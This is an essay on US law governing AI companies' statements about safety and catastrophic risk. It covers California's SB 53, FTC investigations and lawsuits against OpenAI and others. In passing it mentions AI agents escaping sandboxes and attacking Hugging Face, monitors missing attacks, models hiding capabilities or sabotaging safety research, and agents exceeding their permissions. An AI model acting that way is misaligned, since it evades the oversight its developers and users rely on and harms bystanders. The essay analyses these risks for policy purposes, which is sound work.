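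Testimony to a legislature is the clearest example of noncommercial speech, because lawmakers are the intended audience and the executive is there to influence the law. The constitutional right to petition the government protects such testimony, and a California privilege for statements in legislative proceedings blocks most civil suits over it. Knowingly false testimony can still be a crime. And if the company later put a clip of the testimony on its sales page, it would be repeating the claim to potential customers, and the *Kasky* test could apply.

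The *Kasky* test would probably cover only some of the statements California objects to. The easiest statements for the state to challenge will be specific claims about monitoring that OpenAI made where customers were likely to see them. Statements about the company's hopes, or about what the industry ought to do, are much weaker evidence of deception.

### The federal investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI developers, and in October it demanded documents. An investigation is not an accusation, and the agency can close one without bringing a case.

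The Federal Trade Commission has asked OpenAI for information before. In 2023 it investigated whether the company had harmed people through false statements by ChatGPT or poor data security. In 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they tested the effects of companion chatbots on children. Those orders were part of a study, which the agency can carry out without suspecting any company of breaking the law.

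The FTC could not rely on *Kasky* in federal court. Federal judges usually start from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court considered a condom maker's pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease. The pamphlets discussed public health, but the Court held that they were commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a product and the company had an economic motive for sending them. It relied on the combination, since none of these facts was enough by itself. A system card that accompanies a product would fit that approach fairly well. If a blog post discussed experimental agents and mentioned no product, the FTC would find it harder than California would to show that the post was commercial speech.

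The FTC and California also have different remedies. A 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped the FTC from using its main route into federal court to make companies repay customers. Its first case against a company over deceptive statements may therefore end in an order about future conduct, with penalties only if the company breaks the order. California can seek penalties for statements OpenAI has already made.

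The FTC can compare several companies at once, which would be hard to do in California's suit against OpenAI. Under the substantiation rule, it can also ask what evidence a company had when it said its tests were under control. For OpenAI, the most informative documents would probably be internal reports, written before the July attack, about whether its monitoring worked. Investigators could compare these with the company's public statements at the time.

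## California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

Florida and California are suing OpenAI under laws that apply to sellers of almost anything. California also bans companies that develop the most advanced AI from making certain misleading statements about its most serious risks. This rule, which applies only to those companies, is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. In some ways it is more lenient than ordinary consumer law.

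### Which companies and statements the rule covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which the enacted text defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

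The rule itself is in the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It bans "materially false or misleading" statements on three subjects:

- catastrophic risk from the company's frontier models
- how the company manages that risk
- whether the company is following its own frontier AI framework (large developers only)

A frontier AI framework is a safety policy that each large developer must write, publish and follow. It must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what the developer does to reduce the danger. The state doesn't set a minimum level of safety. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

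A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

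This definition excludes most of what Florida complains about. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, that would not count as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident would have killed more than 50 people. So the claim "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is a matter for ordinary consumer law. But a statement can break the rule before any disaster happens, because the definition covers the risk of one. A company that falsely said its test models could not reach the internet might be misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk, even if no model had ever escaped.

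The rule also applies to exaggeration. A company that overstated a model's ability to help build weapons, perhaps to make the model seem impressive, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

### What "materially" and "good faith" add

SB 53 doesn't define "materially". The consumer-law meaning depends on buyers' choices, which fits poorly here because many readers of a safety framework are officials, researchers or worried citizens who may never buy anything from the company. A court would more likely ask whether the statement would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk or of the company's precautions. On that reading, a company would not be making a materially false statement if it wrote in a system card that a test had 300 questions when it had 298. It probably would be if it wrote that outside experts ran the test when its own staff did.

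The larger difference from consumer law is an exception for statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer hires a respected laboratory to test whether its model can help make nerve gas, and the laboratory mixes up the results and wrongly reports that it can't. If the developer repeats that finding, its statement is false but probably exempt. A chief scientist who sincerely believes the same thing and says so without any tests has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

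| Question | Ordinary deception test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Almost any seller | Frontier developers, with an extra rule for large ones |
| Which subjects? | Anything that matters to a buyer | Catastrophic risk, its management and the company's framework |
| Whose understanding counts? | A reasonable consumer's | Not specified |
| Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | No | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
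| Must the company have evidence first? | Yes, for objective claims | Not expressly, but evidence helps to show reasonableness |
| Must the statement promote a sale? | In practice, usually | No |
| Who can seek penalties? | The FTC in some cases, and state attorneys general | California's attorney general only |

SB 53 therefore covers statements in more settings than consumer law does, but it is narrower in nearly every other respect. Its breadth may create constitutional problems, because the *Kasky* test covers only commercial speech. If a frontier developer's chief executive writes an essay about the future of humanity, a court might treat it as part of a public debate and refuse to apply SB 53 to it.

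Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban, but the act sets no penalty for them. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

SB 53 adds to a company's duties under other laws, so the attorney general can still use the Unfair Competition Law against the same statement. That law has no good-faith exception. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so if a court counts more than 400 violations, the total can exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation. This may help explain why California cited the Unfair Competition Law on the first page of its complaint against OpenAI.

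### How the legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 began as a response to Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a tougher bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required outside audits and safety precautions before training, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom then appointed a group of experts, which recommended an approach based mainly on transparency. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, wrote that approach into SB 53.

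In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill banned misleading statements about catastrophic risk without any exception for good faith. The committee also wanted independent auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether companies were following their own safety policies. By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was listing the changes made to meet opponents' concerns:

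- The legislature added the good-faith exception.
- It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- It dropped the audits.
- It raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- It let companies report the risks of models they use only internally to a state office in confidence, where the earlier bill had required publication.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still thought the bill too harsh. They complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

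A few changes made the bill stricter. The July version counted a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and it did not separately ban misleading claims about following a safety framework.

Dropping the audits probably mattered more than lowering the penalty. Outsiders can't easily check a company's description of its own safety work, and a fine deters little if nobody is likely to discover a false statement. As ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report violations, but the legislature removed that protection for contractors, who may include the outside experts who test a model.

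The narrowing also affected whether developers had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required them to report a loss of control that damaged property. The final act requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured, or in a few other serious circumstances. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

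### New York and Illinois

New York has a similar rule in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pao, Brien and Quinn say in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that the act expressly bans materially false or misleading statements in what developers send the state, including confidential risk summaries and reports of safety incidents. Companies must report those incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline will lead to more honest errors in first reports, so it will matter how New York treats companies that correct them promptly.

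Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The main difference is that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster says. Audits address a gap in California's law, because an auditor can discover that a company is not following its framework as it claims before an accident reveals it. Illinois can also use its ordinary consumer-fraud statute against a company that misleads its customers.

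### A safety claim based on indirect tests

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards on such a model in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

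OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It explained this reading in the system card and said there that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. It based that conclusion on "proxy evaluations" and its own experts' judgment.

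A proxy evaluation measures something easier in place of the ability that matters. For example, a company might give a model tasks that take a programmer several hours and use the results to estimate whether it could run a project for several weeks. A proxy is often the best test available, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test. But a model can fail a proxy test for reasons largely unrelated to its abilities, such as poor instructions, missing tools or too little time.

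The number of attempts matters too. A model with a 14 percent chance of success on each of 20 test tasks would still fail all of them about one time in twenty. That success rate might be of little use to an employer but very useful to an attacker who can run the model a thousand times. So a company whose model failed every test could still be wrong to say that the model cannot do the task.

Other companies besides OpenAI leave such a gap. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, examined reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims. He mainly complained that the companies rarely explained why their models' results, which often looked strong, should reassure anyone. For example, a company might report a model's score on a biology test without saying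 how experts score or what score would have worried the company.

The statement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy was clearly material under SB 53, because OpenAI relied on it to justify omitting the safeguards. It is less clear whether the statement was misleading. OpenAI wrote that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability, which is weaker than saying the model lacked it, and disclosed that the tests were proxies. But the Midas Project says an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. If that is right, OpenAI had reason to doubt a reassuring result from its own tests.

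The good-faith exception would also help OpenAI, because its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and reasonable experts can disagree about how to measure autonomy. This statement seems defensible on the public evidence, though a court might rule otherwise if internal documents showed that staff had distrusted the tests.

OpenAI's claim that it followed its framework is harder to defend. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the Midas Project, that OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards" but concedes on a later page that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could have clarified the wording before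 it had a model that triggered the requirement.

A company can also be liable for failing to follow its framework, even if it says nothing about its compliance, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply to that violation. If a court decided that the framework plainly required the safeguards, OpenAI could avoid a penalty for its statement and still owe one for leaving the safeguards out.

### When a company changes its promise

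A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that the company couldn't provide. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic's staff gave two main reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put people under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

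Karnofsky's reason bears on honesty because a company's staff have a strong motive to interpret doubtful results as reassuring if finding a dangerous ability would stop the company's main project. A weaker commitment reduces that motive and might make the company's reports more candid, but the company has then promised to do less about whatever it finds.

Openly withdrawing a promise does not make it a false statement, though people who relied on the old policy may reasonably feel let down. The original promise would have been deceptive if Anthropic had never meant to keep it, but nothing in Karnofsky's account suggests that. Anthropic would also mislead people if it kept advertising the pause after removing it, or if it stopped following the policy while saying that it still did.

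xAI's conduct in 2025 was a different kind of problem. In August, before SB 53 took effect, the company published a policy against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If the policy contained no such exception, xAI broke a commitment that was still in force, whereas Anthropic ended one. Under SB 53, a large developer that did what xAI did could face a penalty for not following its framework.

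SB 53 expressly allows companies to revise their frameworks. A large developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can then examine both, but a company can comply even if its reasons are bad.

The Responsible Scaling Policy may not be subject to that requirement. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the older policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. If the newer document alone is Anthropic's framework under the law, the company can depart from the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the duty to follow its framework. But it still couldn't lie about following the policy, because that would be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

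### Complaints, but no known penalties

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI in September. The company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but the group says it did not do so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A failure to publish would be easier to prove than a misleading statement, because a required document is either on the company's website or not. It would be harder to establish whether OpenAI's framework required the assessments.

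The Midas Project has also questioned Google. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. A spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's risk evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the release, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was false. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but Google's internal records would show which model Deep Think used.

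By early December 2026 the attorney general did not appear to have sued any company under SB 53. According to the California Department of Justice, he has said his office is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. From January 2027 his office must publish an annual, anonymized summary of whistleblowers' reports, which may show whether employees are using the act.

### When the safety report and the sales pitch disagree

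SB 53 may matter most as a source of evidence for other lawsuits. Companies must now publish detailed documents about risks that their advertisements usually describe briefly and in positive terms. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, warn that customers, investors and regulators can compare the documents with the advertisements.

They give the example of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full account came out after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let important parts of their case continue, partly because Cruise's public account differed so much from what regulators knew.

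The judge also let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", but not over the claim that they were "fully driverless". Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that nobody was sitting behind the wheel, whereas the industry has a technical definition of "Level 4 autonomy" that the judge could compare the cars with. An AI company that says it has "mitigated catastrophic risk" may be open to a lawsuit for the same reason, now that SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk".

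If a company's system card reports that its monitoring software caught 80 percent of simulated attacks, while its sales page promises that the software "stops every attack", the system card is the best evidence against the advertisement. The company would also struggle to claim an honest mistake, because its staff had measured the failure rate. Pao and colleagues advise companies to look for words like "all" and "every" in their public statements and to record the basis for each claim before making it. The FTC's substantiation rule already requires much the same.

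In November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in a filing quoted by Platkin LLP, that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Anthropic could still consistently say in a system card that the risk from its current model is low, because the filing is about how bad a disaster might be and the card is about how likely this model is to cause one. The filing would, however, contradict a claim to customers that Anthropic's safeguards had removed the danger altogether.

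Outsiders will be able to make only some of these comparisons. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must generally describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. Their reports to the state on models they use internally are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. A customer who suspects that a company is telling the state one thing and the public another may therefore have to sue to find out.

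## The argument over the same, a stricter or a looser standard

SB 53 does not penalize some honest mistakes that would put an ordinary seller in breach of consumer law, yet it covers statements that consumer law does not. Legislators arrived at this mixture by bargaining, but people who argue from principle usually want something simpler. Some would hold AI companies to the same rules as other sellers, and others want stricter or looser rules. Still others think honesty is the wrong thing to regulate.

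### No exemption and no special burden

FTC leaders from both parties have defended the ordinary standard. Khan, a Democrat, said existing law had no exemption for AI. Ferguson, the Republican who now chairs the agency, has called comprehensive regulation at this stage "foolish" and said the law should treat illegal conduct that involves AI "no differently than when it does not", according to Kim's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*. He told Congress in 2026 that the FTC was a "law enforcer" and "not a general economic regulator", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

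A single standard is predictable, because companies and judges have decades of decisions to work from. Officials would also find it harder to interpret the rule in favor of a particular company or cause, since any new reading would apply to pizza chains and tire makers too.

The ordinary standard is already stricter for dangerous products, because under the Pfizer factors the evidence a seller needs grows with the damage a false claim could do. Suppose a developer advertises that its agent wrongly deletes a customer's files in fewer than one task in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the agent would still complete 3,000 test tasks without an error about 5 percent of the time, so a careful statistician would want at least roughly 3,000 error-free tests. A claim of fewer than one in a million would require about three million. No feasible number of tests could support the claim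 "our model will never contribute to a disaster", so the company could not make it under the ordinary standard.

Sayyed sees no need to change the test for a specific, checkable claim about what an AI system can do. Sayyed also holds the FTC to this standard, arguing that its proposed policy on hidden steering relies mainly on one news report about an employee's remarks as evidence that companies distort facts, which is less support than the FTC would expect from an advertiser.

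The best reply is that this standard protects people only as buyers. It covers statements that would affect what someone buys or does with a product, but an organization whose servers an escaped AI agent attacks may never have dealt with the developer. The standard also does little about silence, because a company that says nothing about its testing usually hasn't misled anyone. Jung adds in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026) that the FTC "polices business practices, not publishing". Jung was writing about chatbots' answers, but the same limit would put many executives' essays beyond the agency's reach.

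Supporters of the same standard can answer that its gaps apply to every other seller too. A paint maker, for example, can also write essays and keep quiet about its laboratory. This answer will satisfy only people who think paint and advanced AI pose similar risks to bystanders.

### Why bystanders might need a stricter rule

Several legislatures have decided that AI developers must disclose more than other sellers, and Illinois will also require audits. Even OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law.

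The usual argument against extra rules is that competition keeps sellers honest. Sayyed notes that general AI services are cheap, that customers use them repeatedly, and that reviewers compare rival models almost as soon as they appear. These are good reasons to worry less about exaggerated claims of writing ability, but customers can't compare two companies' sandboxes in the same way. Even if they could, some would choose the cheaper product with the weaker sandbox, because an escape would harm strangers rather than them.

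Sellers of other risky products already have to disclose unfavorable facts about them. In the United States, an advertisement for a prescription drug must summarize its side effects, who should not take it and how well it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires a "fair balance" in how the advertisement presents benefits and risks. A television advertisement must state the most important risks aloud. Under a rule that took effect in 2024, it must also show them as text at the same time, in language consumers can readily understand and without distracting sounds or images.

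Under such a rule, a company that advertises its coding agent as finishing a day's work in an hour might also have to state, just as clearly, that the agent exceeded its permissions in four of every 1,000 test tasks.

The drug rule works because the FDA has already examined the evidence. Since 1962, companies have had to prove through controlled studies that a new drug works before selling it, and the FDA approves a label listing the known risks. Officials can then compare the advertisement with the label. The closest thing to that label for an AI model is a system card, but the developer writes it and usually chooses the tests.

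Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the investment's main risks in their offering documents. If a document contains a material falsehood, or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't.

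Anthropic's statement that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe appeared in a document of this kind. Anyone considering buying a single share was entitled to a list of the company's main risks. A hospital deciding whether to give Claude access to its records has no general right to such a list, although SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish some information about catastrophic risk.

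### What the court found about cigarette makers

The best-known precedent for distrusting an industry's account of its own product is *United States v. Philip Morris*. The federal government sued the major cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had aimed mainly at organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006. Her opinion is 1,682 pages long, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

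She found that the companies had made false and deceptive statements on five topics, listed on the consumer-law blog of the advocacy group Public Citizen:

- the harm smoking does to health
- how addictive smoking and nicotine are
- the supposed health benefits of "light" and "low tar" cigarettes
- the companies' design of cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine
- the harm from secondhand smoke

The findings about low-tar cigarettes most closely resemble a dispute about AI testing. The tar ratings were accurate for the machine that produced them, which puffed on every cigarette in the same way. But people who switched to these cigarettes often inhaled more deeply, smoked more of them or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they could take in as much tar as before. Kessler found that the companies knew this and still promoted the cigarettes as less harmful. An AI company would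 do something similar if it advertised a good safety test score while knowing that the model behaved much worse with real users.

The tobacco companies had argued that their statements were good-faith opinions, as a Department of Justice brief shows, and that the First Amendment protected them. After the ruling, Philip Morris and its parent company called it "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial" (Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

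Supporters of the ordinary standard can claim this case too, because Kessler applied laws against fraud and racketeering that bind any business. But those laws worked slowly. Her ruling came 52 years after the industry published a joint reassurance to smokers in January 1954. The corrective statements she ordered did not run until 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals. She could not make the companies give up past profits because an appeals court had ruled that remedy out. Congress adopted a stricter rule for new claims in 2009, and a company now needs the FDA's permission before marketing a cigarette as less harmful than others.

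Comparing AI companies with cigarette companies is unfair in one important respect. The cigarette companies spent decades denying what their own research showed, but no court has found that a leading AI developer knowingly lied about the danger of its products, and the chief executives of several leading developers have publicly warned of catastrophe.

The best objection to a stricter standard is that officials don't yet know what to make AI companies say. Drug regulators can ask for a trial with an agreed measure of success, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model could escape human control. The Constitution also limits what the government can make sellers say. Sayyed explains that it can generally require them to disclose only information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A count of how often agents escaped their sandboxes last year might qualify if the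 government clearly defined an escape, but a warning that AI could end civilization probably would not, because informed people dispute it.

Extra rules may also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Ferguson has warned that hasty regulation would "squelch innovation" and "further entrench Big Tech incumbents", which can afford more lawyers than start-ups can. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Ferguson also doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

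These objections are much stronger against compulsory warnings than against audits. An auditor who checks whether a company ran the tests it described doesn't need a theory of how dangerous AI is.

### Room to be wrong

Some people would give companies more freedom to talk about risks and the future. Two honest experts can read the same test results and disagree about what a model could do, so a law that penalizes whichever one turns out to be wrong may be punishing bad luck. Whether advanced AI endangers the public is also a political question, and voters need to hear from the people who build it. Justice Chin made a similar argument for Nike in his *Kasky* dissent.

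The free-speech argument sometimes goes too far. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) points out that the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection even though companies sell them for profit. That ruling may help protect a chatbot's answers, but it offers much less protection for a company's factual claims about the chatbot, just as a game's protection doesn't extend to a false statement on the box about which computers can run it.

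A more practical worry is that the company that says the most faces the most liability. Suppose one developer publishes a safety report with 500 factual statements and its rival publishes one with ten. If each statement has an independent 1 percent chance of containing an honest error, the longer report has a 99 percent chance of at least one error and the shorter report has less than a 10 percent chance. A law that penalized every error would favor the rival, which told the public much less. Actual laws are milder because they require an error to be material, which a trivial mistake isn't.

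In an online discussion of SB 53 after California's governor signed it, one participant applied this worry to the act's new ban on misleading statements. They argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, especially when their views differ from prevailing opinion. Another replied that the act also forces companies to publish information about the risk, and that if it makes them say enough, a penalty for falsehoods told in bad faith does more good than harm. The first answered that the act doesn't require podcasts or blog posts, so companies still have a reason to keep quiet there.

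Both seem right. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that the next model is probably safe takes a small legal risk that they could avoid by changing the subject. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the company might also have to show that the statement was reasonable. The first participant claimed only that this incentive exists, and took no position on whether the act as a whole would make companies say less.

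### What happened after Congress protected forecasts

The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts to investors provides some evidence about how companies respond to a looser standard. Congress's negotiators had said fear of lawsuits "muzzled" managers, and that technology companies with volatile earnings were especially vulnerable. Bruce Vanyo, a Silicon Valley securities lawyer, predicted the new law would encourage many companies "to go out and talk about the future" (MD+DI's *Litigation Reform Opens Door to Freer Investor Information*).

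Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, tested this by comparing the earnings and sales forecasts of 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after the law passed. Significantly more companies issued forecasts afterwards, and the average number of forecasts also rose.

Other changes in the late 1990s could have caused the increase, so the researchers also estimated each company's risk of being sued. The increase was largest among the companies at greatest risk, as we would expect if fear of lawsuits had been holding forecasts back. The researchers found no significant change in the forecasts' accuracy, in either the size or the direction of the errors, so the extra forecasts don't seem to have been worse than the old ones.

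The study's result supports a looser standard, but the safe harbor may not be the only cause. The 1995 law also hindered investors' lawsuits in other ways, such as by delaying their access to companies' documents. The technology boom may have given companies more to forecast, and the fastest-growing companies may also have been the most likely to face lawsuits.

A statement about catastrophic risk is also harder to check than a sales forecast. Investors learn within months whether a forecast was right, and a company that keeps exaggerating loses credibility. But nobody may ever learn whether a company was right to call its model "unlikely" to help a terrorist.

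Liability can also make companies say more about risk. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) examined the warnings that companies published under the same law. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits published more warnings, changed them more from year to year and made them easier to read. They added warnings when their legal risk rose but did not remove them when it fell.

The two studies suggest that fear of lawsuits discouraged predictions and encouraged warnings. The 1995 law probably also encouraged warnings, because it protects companies that add meaningful ones to their forecasts. SB 53 doesn't offer the same protection, because a warning about catastrophic risk can itself be a misleading statement. A legislature that wanted more candor could protect a company that made a mistaken risk estimate if it had published the tests behind the estimate, their known weaknesses and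 the main reasons for doubt.

There is also some evidence that making lawsuits harder to bring can discourage weak ones. *Do the Merits Matter More* (Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson, 2007) found that allegations of insider trading matched insiders' actual sales more closely after the 1995 law than before it. Companies' accounting data also became related to how the suits ended. One result went the other way, since unusual insider selling was related to outcomes only before the law. The researchers concluded that the law had discouraged frivolous suits.

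The ordinary rules already protect a sincere forecast with a reasonable basis, even if it turns out to be wrong, and this is the best reply to the looser view. A looser rule would therefore most benefit speakers who don't believe their forecasts or have little evidence for them. It would also spare honest companies the potentially substantial cost of proving their honesty in court. But the cigarette companies also said that the science was unsettled, and Kessler found that their internal documents contradicted them. A rule that kept such documents out of court would have protected the cigarette companies too.

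### A truthful company can still do harm

The main argument for regulating what AI companies do, and treating their honesty as secondary, is that honesty alone does not protect people from a dangerous product. A developer could accurately tell everyone that its agents escape from one test in a hundred and sometimes attack strangers' computers, and the strangers would be no safer.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups took that approach in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups allege that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

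The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, but their case is about unlawful conduct and public nuisance more than deception. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- building artificial general intelligence, or AI that goes beyond it
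- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that hacks other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer could lose control of

The complaint filed by Platkin LLP calls the companies "frank" about the danger, rather than accusing them of hiding it, and says they "are not wrong". It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He may have been half joking, since he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. The complaint also cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

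This use of the executives' warnings gives the looser view some unexpected support. A company that had never discussed catastrophe would have given the plaintiffs less to quote, so candor can hurt a company even in a lawsuit that doesn't depend on dishonesty. The warnings are also limited as evidence, because an executive's fear about the whole field doesn't show that a particular model is dangerous. They do make it harder for the company to say that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

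Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the lawsuit by early December.

The groups first have to show that they have lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, as Swenson reports. That may be enough, because in 2023 California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

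Getting the order they want will be harder. California judges can decline to use their powers under the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to make complex economic policy. A judge in this case would have to decide what counts as artificial general intelligence and whether stopping five companies would make people safer if others continued. President Trump has favored rapid development partly to stay ahead of China, and an order from a San Francisco court would not bind Chinese developers.

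The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports. That is an ambitious remedy for cases that also allege deception, since the usual remedy for a false advertisement is to correct it. After Florida asked for an order against new models, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

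Ordinary consumer law can also apply to some dangerous conduct. The FTC Act's ban on unfair practices covers those that cause substantial injuries consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injuries. FTC Chairman Ferguson has warned that people will answer for what "rogue" AI does (Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, contrasts the agency's new position with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, where he objected to blaming a developer for its customers' misuse. The two positions are compatible if nobody outside the company directed the agent to do harm.

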